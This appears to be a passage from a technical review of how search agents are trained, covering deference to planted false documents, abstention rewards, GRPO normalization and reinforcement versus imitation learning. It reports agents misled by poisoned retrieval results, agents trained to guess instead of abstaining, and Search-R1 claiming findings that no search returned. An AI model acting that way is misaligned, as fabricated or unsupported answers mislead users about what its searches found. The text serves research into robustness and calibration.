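Every system in the table gave more wrong answers with false documents than with irrelevant ones. The figures for AutoRefine and DR-Tulu look better than they should, because many of their rollouts ended without a valid answer. The GPT-5 systems more often declined to answer or kept searching until they ran out of tool calls.

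Rousseau and colleagues suggest that narrow reinforcement learning rewards produce brittle models. Their comparison can't establish this, because the GPT-5 systems differ from the small agents in much more than training, and the researchers didn't test the small agents' base models.

Tests with half-false results are more informative because the false documents disagreed with each other and the true ones agreed, so an agent that searched several times could have picked out the consistent answer. Search-R1 answered 80.2% correctly with true documents, 10.5% with false ones, and 51.0% with an even mix. If it had believed one document at random, it would have got about 45%, the average of its scores with true and false documents. Search-R1 did little better than that, and AutoRefine did no better. GPT-5 nano with high reasoning scored 67.0%, 16 points above the average of its own two scores.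 This comparison is crude, because many questions need more than one document.

False documents also made Search-R1 miss questions it could answer from its own knowledge. Without search, it answered 32% of the HotpotQA questions correctly. With only false documents, it answered 10.5% of the HotpotQA and BrowseComp-Plus questions combined. It got almost none of the BrowseComp-Plus questions right, which implies an accuracy of about 21% on HotpotQA.

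Signs of an unreliable source had no clear effect on Search-R1's accuracy, which stayed between 78% and 80% when factually correct documents appeared to come from known misinformation sites. Ignoring the source did not hurt its accuracy here, and the same is true when it searches a clean Wikipedia.

### Training on altered collections

The same study that measured deference also proposes a remedy, EchoSpec, which changes the collection during training. It has five kinds of alteration:

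- paraphrased copies of the true passage
- copies of a false claim
- copies of the same claim with the true answer
- a primary passage rewritten to state a different answer, which then becomes the correct one
- deletion of the evidence, after which the agent should abstain.

The true and false claims use the same wording, so the agent can't tell them apart by style or by counting copies and has to look for the primary passage.

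Agents rarely do this on their own, so EchoSpec begins with a warm start. Yang and colleagues gave a 32B model the altered questions along with a list of the pages it needed to solve them. They kept the rollouts that used the evidence to reach the right answer, removed the list, and trained the smaller model to imitate them.

The second stage uses a variant of GRPO, with six rollouts on the normal collection and six on an altered one. A correct answer earns 1 if the agent retrieved the primary passage and 0.25 if it didn't. The reward also includes a bonus for retrieving the needed pages, a penalty for wrong answers and credit for justified abstention. The table shows results, in per cent, for the 7B model with eight false copies.

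| Training | Found the true passage | Correct | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 5.5 | 58.8 |
| Exact-match reward | 15.9 | 8.1 | 67.7 |
| Warm start only | 21.0 | 13.9 | 47.2 |
| Warm start and reinforcement learning | 25.8 | 16.7 | 28.9 |

Deference also fell to about 30% with a 3B Qwen model and with Llama-3.1-8B. It stayed at 25% to 29% with retrievers that the agent hadn't used in training. Removing either the bonus for needed pages or the lower reward for answers without the primary passage hardly changed deference. Without the warm start, deference was still 69.4% after reinforcement learning.

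Even after training, the agent found the true passage on only a quarter of the questions. It averaged 34.9% exact match on the seven usual test sets, below Search-R1's 38.4%, partly because it declined to answer some questions.

### Weighing sources or searching longer

With eight false copies, EchoSpec's agent showed about half as much deference as the Search-R1 agent forced to make at least three searches. Searching more does not explain the difference, because EchoSpec's agent made fewer searches per question (2.8 against 3.2) and found the true passage slightly less often. On the two test sets, it deferred on 5.6% and 13.0% of questions when it had the true passage, compared with 25% to 34% for the agents in the earlier test.

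This is a form of weighing, but possibly a narrow one. The false passages were always bare assertions, and the primary passage was always a Wikipedia article that gave some context, so an agent could do well by preferring the article. Training reinforces this preference, because when the article is rewritten to state something else, the agent is rewarded for repeating it. Yang and colleagues didn't test a false page that looks as detailed as the true one.

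One result suggests that the agent partly learned to recognize the language model that wrote the false claims in training. Deference to false claims was 19.0% on the test set where that model wrote them, and 38.8% on the set where a different model did. Almost all of the difference came from cases where the agent hadn't found the true passage.

The agent also became less likely to accept true claims. With eight copies of the correct answer, it scored 44.2% and 43.3% on the two sets, while Search-R1 scored 62.5% and 50.7%. It can't avoid this lower accuracy, because it can't distinguish true unsupported claims from false ones.

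### Training an agent to test its own hypotheses

*FALCA* (Dou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related failure, in which an agent settles on an early guess and then looks only for evidence that supports it. One copy of a 4B model, the Searcher, proposes candidate answers. Other copies, the Falsifiers, each search for evidence against one candidate. Each reports whether its candidate fails, survives or remains uncertain, and the Searcher revises its plan.

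The model first imitates successful rollouts of this process. Reinforcement learning then combines a reward for the final answer, credit for reaching intermediate goals, and a score for each step. A judge model scores the steps, partly on whether they disprove an unsupported guess or resolve a conflict between sources.

The untrained model averaged 51.8% on five difficult search tests with the ordinary setup and 55.5% with Falsifiers. After training, it averaged 64.7%. Removing the Falsifiers from the full system lowered the score to 52.8%, and training by imitation alone gave 60.5%.

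None of the five tests includes planted false documents, so these gains don't measure resistance to misinformation. The evidence that the agent drops wrong guesses is one published example, in which a Falsifier rejected Alibaba because details such as its listing year didn't fit, and the Searcher then found the right company.

The effect of the step-level rewards is also hard to separate from the effect of more searching. The agent averaged 64.7% with 63.6 searches per question under step-level rewards, and 61.2% with 47.7 searches under ordinary GRPO-style credit. Dou and colleagues don't report a comparison with the number of searches held equal.

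A Falsifier's fresh context should make it less biased toward the Searcher's guess, but it isn't an independent source. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that, in general, agents with the same model and documents may add much less information than you would expect from their number. FALCA's Searcher and Falsifiers share both, so eight copies of a false claim could fill the Falsifier's search results too.

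## When the evidence is missing: guessing or abstaining

Sometimes the agent can't reach any document that answers the question. It can then guess, or it can abstain, which means declining to answer because the evidence is insufficient. An outcome reward almost always favors guessing.

### Why exact match pays for guessing

Under exact match, "I don't know" scores 0, like any other answer that doesn't match the reference. If the agent's best guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing scores *p* on average, so it scores higher than abstaining even when *p* is 1%. Token F1 favors guessing slightly more because it gives partial credit.

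A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ, the average reward for guessing is

p − (1 − p) · λ

The expected reward for answering is above 0 only if *p*, the agent's chance of being right, is greater than λ / (1 + λ). With λ = 0.25, the agent should answer only if *p* exceeds 20%, and with λ = 1 only if it exceeds 50%. Exact match has λ = 0, so the threshold is zero. A developer who wants answers only when *p* exceeds 90% would need λ = 9.

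Rewarding abstention works the same way. If a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns *r*, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when *p* is greater than *r*, so *r* = 0.2 sets the same threshold as λ = 0.25.

The agents that Shao and colleagues tested were right only 8.4% of the time without supporting evidence, so on average even a small penalty (any λ above about 0.09) would have made abstaining the better choice.

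### How GRPO cancels the penalty

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which magnifies small search penalties and evidence bonuses and also cancels λ. The table shows a group of four rollouts in which one abstains and three give wrong answers.

| λ | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of the abstention | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0075 | 0.0043 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
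| 0.25 | −0.19 | 0.11 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 | −0.75 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

When no rollout in a group has the right answer, the size of the penalty λ for a wrong answer doesn't affect the advantages, because the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both proportional to λ. Yang and colleagues, who ran the test with planted false claims, prove this. If *k* of the *G* rollouts abstain, each abstention gets an advantage of √((G − k) / k).

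Training therefore reinforces this abstention as strongly as it reinforces a single right answer among three wrong ones. Without the division, at λ = 0.1, the right answer would get 0.825 and the abstention 0.075.

As a result, the agent abstains too often. Suppose λ is 0.1 and, of four rollouts, one abstains and three answer. By the rule, answering is better once *p* exceeds 9%, but with normalization the abstention's average advantage stays positive until *p* reaches about 35%. When Yang and colleagues trained an agent with ordinary GRPO at λ = 0.1, it was abstaining on 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps.

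With only the mean subtracted, abstention on questions without evidence rose from 31.3% to 44.9% as the penalty λ rose from 0 to 0.2, while accuracy on the normal collection fell from 24.7% to 20.9%.

The same division distorts other rewards that depend on uncertainty. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B to predict the probability that disabling a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 0.29 with GRPO and 0.04 with PPO or with GRPO without the division, while accuracy was about the same. With the division, the model became overconfident rather than abstaining too often. *AlphaBet* (2026) found a similar distortion in a model that forecasts events.

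The remedy is to drop the division, which isn't essential to comparing rollouts within a group. The variant Dr. GRPO does this (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026).

### What training does to abstention

Yang and colleagues directly measured how training reduces abstention. For each question, they removed the passage that states the answer, then repeatedly searched for the answer and deleted related passages that contained it until none turned up. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of these questions when the prompt allowed it to. Within 100 steps of Search-R1's exact-match training, the rate fell to between 3% and 14% in three runs.

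One of the deleted facts was the American football player Colin Kaepernick's preferred childhood nickname. An agent trained with exact match made up a plausible nickname. Search-R1 sent nearly the same query three times and then gave a vague answer.

The 47% overstates what the model lost, because all the tested models abstained only 5 to 10 points less often when the evidence was available. Much of the untrained model's abstention was general reluctance to answer, which looks like good judgment on a test with only unanswerable questions.

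The prompt also affects how often an agent abstains. The released Search-R1 abstained on 0.2% of the questions without evidence under its own prompt, and on 36.6% under a prompt that allowed abstention. Perhaps Search-R1 rarely abstained during training, so training had little abstention to suppress. Yang and colleagues' own agents were allowed to abstain throughout training and learned not to.

*BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the ReSearch agent trained from it on 80 multi-hop questions. Both prompts told the model to say "I DON'T KNOW" if it couldn't solve the question. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

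| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 33 | 32 | 15 |
| After | 41 | 36 | 3 |

Training produced eight more right answers and four more wrong ones. By the λ rule, the trained agent is better unless the penalty for a wrong answer is more than twice the credit for a right one. But its user loses most of the warnings and gets 36 wrong answers that look like the right ones.

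The effect also occurs outside search. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems could cut refusals of unanswerable questions by more than 80%.

The one published rollout in which DeepResearcher reports that it hasn't found an answer is weak evidence against this. DeepResearcher's reward gave no credit for a refusal, so this behavior probably carried over from the base model. Zheng and colleagues point out that the usual test scores don't take refusals into account.

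### Rewarding abstention

One remedy is to add unanswerable questions to the training set and reward only abstention on them. Shi, Zhao and Song replaced 10% of their mathematics problems with unanswerable versions and trained with PPO. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions, up from 9%, and its accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 0 to 7 points. They didn't test factual questions that do have answers, so the model may have learned to refuse those too.

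Training search agents on unanswerable questions had unpredictable effects. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) made 30% of the training questions unanswerable. An agent trained from scratch then abstained on 52% of the test questions, while one that had first imitated example rollouts abstained on 2%.

A fixed reward for abstaining was worse. With *r* = 0.05, the agent trained from scratch abstained on 99.9% of questions and got none right. Under the threshold rule, a reward this small should discourage only answers with less than a 5% chance of being right. Normalization probably explains much of the collapse, because in a group without a right answer, a bonus of 0.05 has the same effect on training as one of 0.5.

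BAPO (Boundary-Aware Policy Optimization) gives a reward of 0.5 for an abstention only if none of the eight rollouts on a question is right. With this condition alone, a 3B model abstained on 35.2% of questions, and its accuracy fell to 37.8%, compared with 45.1% for ordinary GRPO. Liu and colleagues therefore withhold the bonus until accuracy on validation questions stops rising, unless abstentions fall below 5%. After that, they withhold it only on questions where the eight rollouts gave at least four different answers, which they take as a sign that the model is still exploring. The full method abstained on 16.8% of questions and kept accuracy at 44.8%. Normalization makes the size of the bonus almost irrelevant, so the method has to rely mainly on its timing.

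AWA-RL, the method of Zhang, Fan and colleagues, gives each question its own abstention reward. Before this training, they estimate the probability *p* that the agent answers the question correctly, and set

r = 1 − p^γ

where γ, the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, answering pays above a 50% chance of success. With γ = 0.2, the best setting, it pays above about 25%. A second term lowers *r* when the agent abstains more than expected, and can make it negative. Normalization can hide the size of a reward but not its sign, so this term can still pull the agent back from abstaining.

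EchoSpec's reward uses λ = 0.1 and subtracts only the mean. A right answer earns less without the primary passage, so the chance of being right above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining rises from 9% with the passage to 29% without it.

The table compares each method with a similar agent trained without a reward for abstaining. All are 7B models. The figures are percentages of questions. Some are calculated from the published accuracy and precision (the share of attempted answers that are right).

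| Agent | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, four multi-hop sets | 51.7 | 48.3 | 0 |
| BAPO | 50.5 | 35.9 | 13.6 |
| Imitation and GRPO, three multi-hop sets | 55.2 | 43.6 | 1.2 |
| AWA-RL (γ = 0.2) | 52.9 | 27.9 | 19.2 |
| Exact-match reward, seven sets | 36.5 | 61.6 | 1.9 |
| EchoSpec | 34.9 | 39.3 | 25.8 |

Each method lowers accuracy by one or two points and the share of wrong answers by 12 to 22 points. This is worthwhile if the harm of a wrong answer, as a fraction of the value of a right one, is more than about 0.09 for BAPO, 0.15 for AWA-RL and 0.07 for EchoSpec. Few users would put the harm lower than that.

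The agents chose reasonably well when to abstain. The matching GRPO agents failed on 75% to 77% of the questions that BAPO's agents declined. Search-R1 was wrong on 78% of the questions that EchoSpec declined, compared with 62% of all questions. So the other agents answered roughly one in four of the declined questions correctly.

EchoSpec's results on missing evidence are less convincing. Its Qwen agent abstained on 37.6% of questions when the evidence was deleted and 27.8% when it was intact, a gap hardly wider than the untrained model's. The gap was much wider for the Llama-3.1-8B version, at 52.5% and 25.0%, but that result comes from a single run.

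AWA-RL's gains may not carry over to other setups. When Yang and colleagues tested the released model on questions with deleted evidence, it never explicitly abstained. In 60% of rollouts it tried to search a fifth time, over the limit of four, and in 27% it guessed wrongly. The limit may have cut it off before it would have abstained, but it rarely abstained on ordinary questions either (at most about 1%).

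AWA-RL ties the reward to what the model can already answer, and language models know less about minority cultures and less common languages. Zhang, Fan and colleagues warn that agents trained this way could refuse questions about these subjects more often than those about other subjects.

### A search tool that can refuse

A search engine returns its closest matches even when nothing in the collection answers the question, which may itself encourage a model to answer. *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten large models on 889 unanswerable multi-hop questions, which contain a false premise, leave out necessary details or ask for something unknown. The best model declined for the right reason on 42.9% of them. Nine of the ten models did so less often with search than without. Adding search undid 20% to 67% of a model's correct refusals and fixed only 4% to 17% of its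 failures.

*Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, October 2026) tested what happens when the search tool reports that it found nothing. The study took 557 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA and hid every passage that contained the answer. In the main condition, the tool replied to each query that it had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information. None of the agents was trained for this test. The table gives percentages averaged over the two datasets. Where a row's last three figures don't add up to 100, the remaining runs ended without an answer.

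| Agent | Abstains, normal tool | Abstains, tool refuses | Right from memory, tool refuses | Wrong, tool refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 94 | 1 | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 31 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 57 | 11 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 3 | 33 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 4 | 45 | 47 |
| Search-R1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 94 |

Search-R1 reacted by searching more, then answered anyway. In 72% of its wrong rollouts, its reasoning reported a finding that no search had returned. For example, after four refusals in a row, it wrote that it had "found out" that the father of Laertes is Polonius, which is true in *Hamlet* but did not come from any search.

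This comparison is somewhat unfair to Search-R1. The other agents' prompt told them to answer "unknown" if they couldn't answer, while Search-R1 kept its own prompt, which has no such instruction. But even when the tool's message suggested answering "unknown", Search-R1 did so only 4% to 5% of the time.

Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory. This isn't clearly a mistake for Opus 5.5, because about half of its answers were right, which would justify answering at any λ up to nearly 1. But users may think a remembered answer came from the search that preceded it. With the normal tool, a system prompt instruction to answer "unknown" without supporting evidence raised abstention in these two models more than any refusal from the tool did, but only to between 11% and 21%.

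The wording of the message strongly affected how often Haiku 4.5 abstained. On Natural Questions, it abstained 25% of the time after a bare code for "no result", 34% after the explanation, and 70% when the message also suggested another query or the answer "unknown". A warning placed above the usual irrelevant passages had almost no effect.

In the main test, the tool always detected correctly when the answer was missing, which no real search engine does. Chandradevan and colleagues also tried a detector based on the search engine's relevance scores, set to wrongly refuse about 5% of answerable questions. With Qwen3-8B, it detected only 16% of the unanswerable questions from Natural Questions and 37% from HotpotQA. A language model that judged each passage detected 61% and 71%, but also refused more than a quarter of the answerable questions.

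## Reinforcement learning compared with supervised imitation

Several of the agents above, including EchoSpec's, imitated example rollouts before reinforcement learning. Most published comparisons of the two methods favor reinforcement learning. But the models trained by imitation in these comparisons usually had weak examples, and in one case probably no examples of searching.

### What each method can teach

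Imitation makes every token of an example rollout more probable. Song and colleagues, who use it in the first stage of R1-Searcher++, leave out the retrieved text, as in reinforcement learning. The standard loss is

L = −(1 / Σ_t I(y_t)) · Σ_t I(y_t) · log π(y_t | everything before it)

where I(y_t) is the same mask as in the PPO and GRPO formulas. Reducing this loss moves the weights in the same direction as the simplest form of reinforcement learning does when the reward is 1. Imitating the model's own successful rollouts is therefore much like a single step of reinforcement learning that pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

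In practice, developers collect the examples for imitation once, often from a stronger model, and keep only those that end in a correct answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new rollouts after every update, and PPO and GRPO also make failed rollouts less likely.

Imitation can teach a model something it never does on its own, but the model also copies the examples' bad habits and gets no feedback when they fail. Reinforcement learning provides that feedback but can strengthen only what the model already does sometimes. This is a serious limit on hard questions. In tests reported in *REDSearcher*, an untrained model with 30 billion parameters and a full set of search tools solved 0.2% of BrowseComp questions. If every question were equally hard, a group of eight rollouts would include a right answer for about 1.6% of questions, and GRPO would provide no learning signal on the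 rest.

### Imitating a model of the same size

Song and colleagues compared the two methods directly for R1-Searcher. For imitation, they had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and kept 4,768 rollouts with good reasoning. The model did not search in about 500 of these. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained the reference answer (cover match).

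| Test set | Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement | Qwen2.5-7B, imitation | Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement | Llama-3.1-8B, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 65.4 | 49.5 | 64.8 | 47.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 63.6 | 54.5 | 59.4 | 51.0 |
| Bamboogle | 52.8 | 46.4 | 50.4 | 46.6 |
| Average | 60.6 | 50.1 | 58.2 | 48.2 |

Song and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning gives better retrieval and generalizes better than supervised imitation. The first claim has reasonable support. The second is weaker, because reinforcement learning's lead is smallest on Bamboogle, the only one of the three test sets that supplied no training questions. With Qwen, that lead is eight questions out of 125.

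The two models also trained on very different amounts of data. The imitation model went through its 4,768 examples three times, while the main stage of reinforcement learning produced about 130,000 rollouts (16 for each of 8,148 questions). The examples came from a 7B model with no search training, so they contained little good searching to copy. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning beats copying a few thousand successes of a mediocre searcher, but it didn't test imitation of a better one.

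Song and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Bamboogle question about when the last king from Britain's House of Hanover died. The model trained with reinforcement learning searched for the last Hanoverian king, found William IV, then searched for the date of his death and answered correctly.

The imitation model first recalled the Hanoverian kings and wrongly identified George III as the last, though George IV and William IV followed him. It then searched for the date of George III's death, found 29 January 1820, and wrote that this "confirms that he was the last king". The date was correct, but it didn't show whether any Hanoverian kings came after him.

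This is one selected example, and Song and colleagues don't count how often such searches occur. But the way developers filter examples could explain the habit. When a teacher starts from a remembered name, the rollout succeeds and goes into the training set if the name is right, but usually fails and is thrown away if the name is wrong. The student is therefore trained on examples in which starting from memory nearly always works. In reinforcement learning, the same wrong guess fails in the model's own rollouts, and training makes it less likely.

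### A baseline that probably never searched

Jin and colleagues report a much larger gap for Search-R1. Their 7B model trained by supervised learning averaged 20.7% exact match over the seven test sets, compared with 43.1% for Search-R1. At 14B the scores were 25.0% and 47.9%.

The supervised baseline in Jin and colleagues' comparison doesn't appear to have been trained to imitate searches. They describe it only by citing a paper on instruction tuning and stating that all methods used the same training data, which consisted of questions and answers from NQ and HotpotQA. They don't mention any example rollouts with searches.

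The supervised model's scores also look like those of a model without a search engine. On PopQA, the supervised 7B model got 12.1%, slightly less than the untrained model answering from memory (14.0%) and far less than the untrained model after one search (39.2%). The supervised model improved a lot only on NQ, one of its two training sets.

So most of the 22-point gap probably comes from having a search engine. A closer comparison is with the model that Jin and colleagues trained by reinforcement without search. At 7B, it averaged 27.6%, about 7 points more than the supervised model. Its lead was about 5 points at 3B and 11 points at 14B. This comparison still isn't quite like for like, because the reinforcement-trained model reasoned before answering and the supervised one may have learned to answer directly.

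### When the teacher knows more than the student

*MMSearch-R1* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7B vision-language model to answer questions about pictures. The model can make at most two web searches, each using either the picture, which returns matching pages, or a written query.

To train the imitation version, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 13,200 questions with the same tools and instructions, discarded the 5,200 rollouts with wrong answers, and trained the 7B model on the other 8,000. They trained the reinforcement version with GRPO on 5,000 questions, giving a lower reward for correct answers that used a search. The reinforcement version beat the imitation version on all five test sets.

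Wu and colleagues also conclude that reinforcement learning needs less data, which is true if one counts questions. But with eight rollouts per question, a single pass through the 5,000 questions produces 40,000 rollouts, five times the number of GPT-4o examples.

The 5,000 questions were also better chosen. Wu and colleagues first trained another model with reinforcement learning on the full collection and used it to sort the questions into those that needed a search and those that didn't. They dropped any question that this model failed in all eight attempts, then balanced the rest. The imitation model's training questions were not selected this way. A fairer test would have GPT-4o write examples for the same 5,000 questions.

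Still, there is good reason to expect imitation to do badly here. Without search, GPT-4o answered 36.0% of the test questions correctly on average, and the untrained 7B model answered 21.9%. When GPT-4o skips a search because it recognizes an aircraft, the example teaches the smaller model to skip the search too, even if it has never seen that aircraft and needs to search. Reinforcement learning avoids this because the smaller model's own successes and failures determine when searching earns more reward. Wu and colleagues found that their reinforcement-trained model searched more often on the two test sets about recent events, where memory helps least.

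### Imitation first, then reinforcement

Many developers now use imitation first, then reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues removed each stage of R1-Searcher++ in turn. The table shows the percentage of answers that a model judge accepted and the number of searches per question.

| Version | Bamboogle, correct | Bamboogle, searches | MuSiQue, correct | MuSiQue, searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
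| Both stages | 59.2 | 1.74 | 32.8 | 2.06 |
| Reinforcement only | 56.8 | 1.96 | 31.6 | 2.49 |
| Imitation only | 45.6 | 0.94 | 19.4 | 1.03 |

Removing imitation lowered scores by one or two points, or three questions on Bamboogle, while removing reinforcement learning lowered them by more than 13 points on both test sets. The model trained only by imitation searched about once per question, too few times for questions that need two or more facts.

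Imitation in this system mainly taught the model the format. The same 7B model did about as well with no training, scoring 52.0% on Bamboogle and 19.0% on MuSiQue with Search-o1's prompts. The model copied its own rollouts, which gave it nothing new to learn about searching, so this ablation provides little evidence about imitating a better searcher.

*REDSearcher* relies on imitation much more heavily, because its agent makes about a hundred tool calls per question. Its developers trained a 30-billion-parameter model in three stages:

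- **Mid-training** on cheap synthetic text. The model practised picking out facts from documents mixed with irrelevant ones, planning, and calling tools whose results a language model had made up. It also learned from long rollouts in a local copy of the web.
- **Imitation** of rollouts with real tools, filtered for correct answers and few failed calls.
- **Reinforcement** with GRPO, in which a model judge gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The developers gave no format reward because the model had already learned the format.

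The table gives scores in per cent on four difficult tests.

| Training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | Humanity's Last Exam | GAIA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 34.7 | 26.8 | 32.3 | 77.4 | 42.8 |
| Mid-training, imitation | 40.4 | 38.8 | 31.3 | 79.1 | 47.4 |
| Mid-training, imitation, reinforcement | 42.1 | 49.8 | 34.3 | 80.1 | 51.6 |

Mid-training and reinforcement learning each added between 4 and 5 points. (Elsewhere the paper gives the final average as 51.3, which makes the gain from reinforcement learning 3.9 points.) About two-thirds of each gain came from BrowseComp-ZH, the Chinese test. On the other three tests, each stage added about 2 points on average.

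Reinforcement also cut the number of tool calls from 100.6 to 90.1 per question, which the developers take as a sign of more efficient searching. They offer a different explanation for a similar drop in the version of the agent that handles images, where training allowed at most 20 turns and so favored short searches. Reinforcement raised that version's scores on eight of nine tests, and the average gain across all nine was 1.6 points.

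REDSearcher has no version trained with reinforcement learning alone, so these results don't show how much it needed imitation. The untrained model's 0.2% success rate suggests that it needed a lot.

Reinforcement learning after imitation doesn't always help, and what it improves depends on the reward. In the experiments with citation-aware rewards, an ordinary outcome reward slightly lowered the imitation-trained agent's score. An outcome reward also made the medical agent more accurate, but it reversed part of what the agent had learned from filtered examples about supporting claims.

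Imitation can also make some behaviors harder to train later. In Zhang, Fan and colleagues' experiments with unanswerable questions, the agent that first imitated examples hardly learned to abstain.

### Demonstrating what the model rarely does

EchoSpec provides the best argument for starting with imitation. Yang and colleagues did so because untrained agents rarely search past the planted false claims, so reinforcement learning has little of that behavior to reward.

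The 32B teacher worked from a list of the pages to find, but the student never saw that list. The student may therefore learn to search for names that the teacher knew only from the list.

Yang and colleagues therefore rejected any rollout that searched for a listed page before its title had appeared in the question or in an earlier search result. When they tried a 7B model as the teacher, about a fifth of its 39,568 rollouts failed this check.

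*Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (StepFun Agent-Team, 2025) describes a similar way to produce demonstrations of self-correction. If a strong model gives a wrong answer, the developers ask it to reflect on the mistake and try again, up to three times. They keep the rollouts that end correctly and delete phrases that reveal the hint, so the correction looks spontaneous. But the strong model reconsidered because its answer had been checked and found wrong. A student model trained on these rollouts has no such check, so it may learn to write about reconsidering without learning when it should.

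The table gives percentages for the 7B model. Besides the earlier results, it includes tests with one false copy, a weaker teacher, and ordinary questions. The last column gives precision on the seven usual test sets, without planted claims.

| Training | Deference, one false copy | Deference, eight false copies | Found the true passage, eight copies | Precision, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
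| None | 41.9 | 58.8 | 7.1 | 41.1 |
| Reinforcement only | 45.4 | 69.4 | 9.4 | 42.4 |
| Imitation only | 20.8 | 47.2 | 21.0 | 47.0 |
| Both | 14.3 | 28.9 | 25.8 | 47.1 |
| Both, with a 7B teacher | 19.8 | 51.5 | 23.5 | 42.9 |

Reinforcement alone didn't reduce deference. Imitation alone halved it with one copy and lowered it by 12 points with eight. Reinforcement after imitation lowered it by another 18 points with eight copies. Teacher quality also mattered, since deference stayed above 50% when a 7B model wrote the examples.

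The results fit Yang and colleagues' explanation, but the behavior was rare rather than missing. The untrained agent found the true passage in 7.1% of its rollouts even with eight false copies. If successes were spread evenly over the questions, about a third of groups of six rollouts would contain at least one. But they probably cluster on easier questions, which would leave many groups with nothing to reinforce. The reinforcement-only result comes from a single run.

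### How few tests use bad search results

Reinforcement after imitation cut EchoSpec's deference by more than a third but raised its precision on ordinary questions by only 0.1 points. Tests on clean collections can therefore be misleading about which kind of training is better, and nearly all comparisons of imitation with reinforcement use clean collections or the ordinary web.

Only two of the experiments described so far, EchoSpec's and the test that gave the medical agent documents for other questions, compare the methods while deliberately making the search results worse. In the medical test, outcome-only reinforcement after imitation raised accuracy, but largely through memory, so the gain isn't evidence of better judgment about documents. The medical experiment also has no version trained by reinforcement alone.

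The effect of changing the search engine is almost as poorly tested. Song and colleagues switched R1-Searcher from a local Wikipedia to Google for Bamboogle, and its cover match improved by 18.2%, but they didn't try this with their imitation-trained model. Yang and colleagues tried two unfamiliar retrievers, but only on the agent that had gone through both stages. Whether reinforcement learning helps search agents cope with a new search engine better than imitation does is still unknown.
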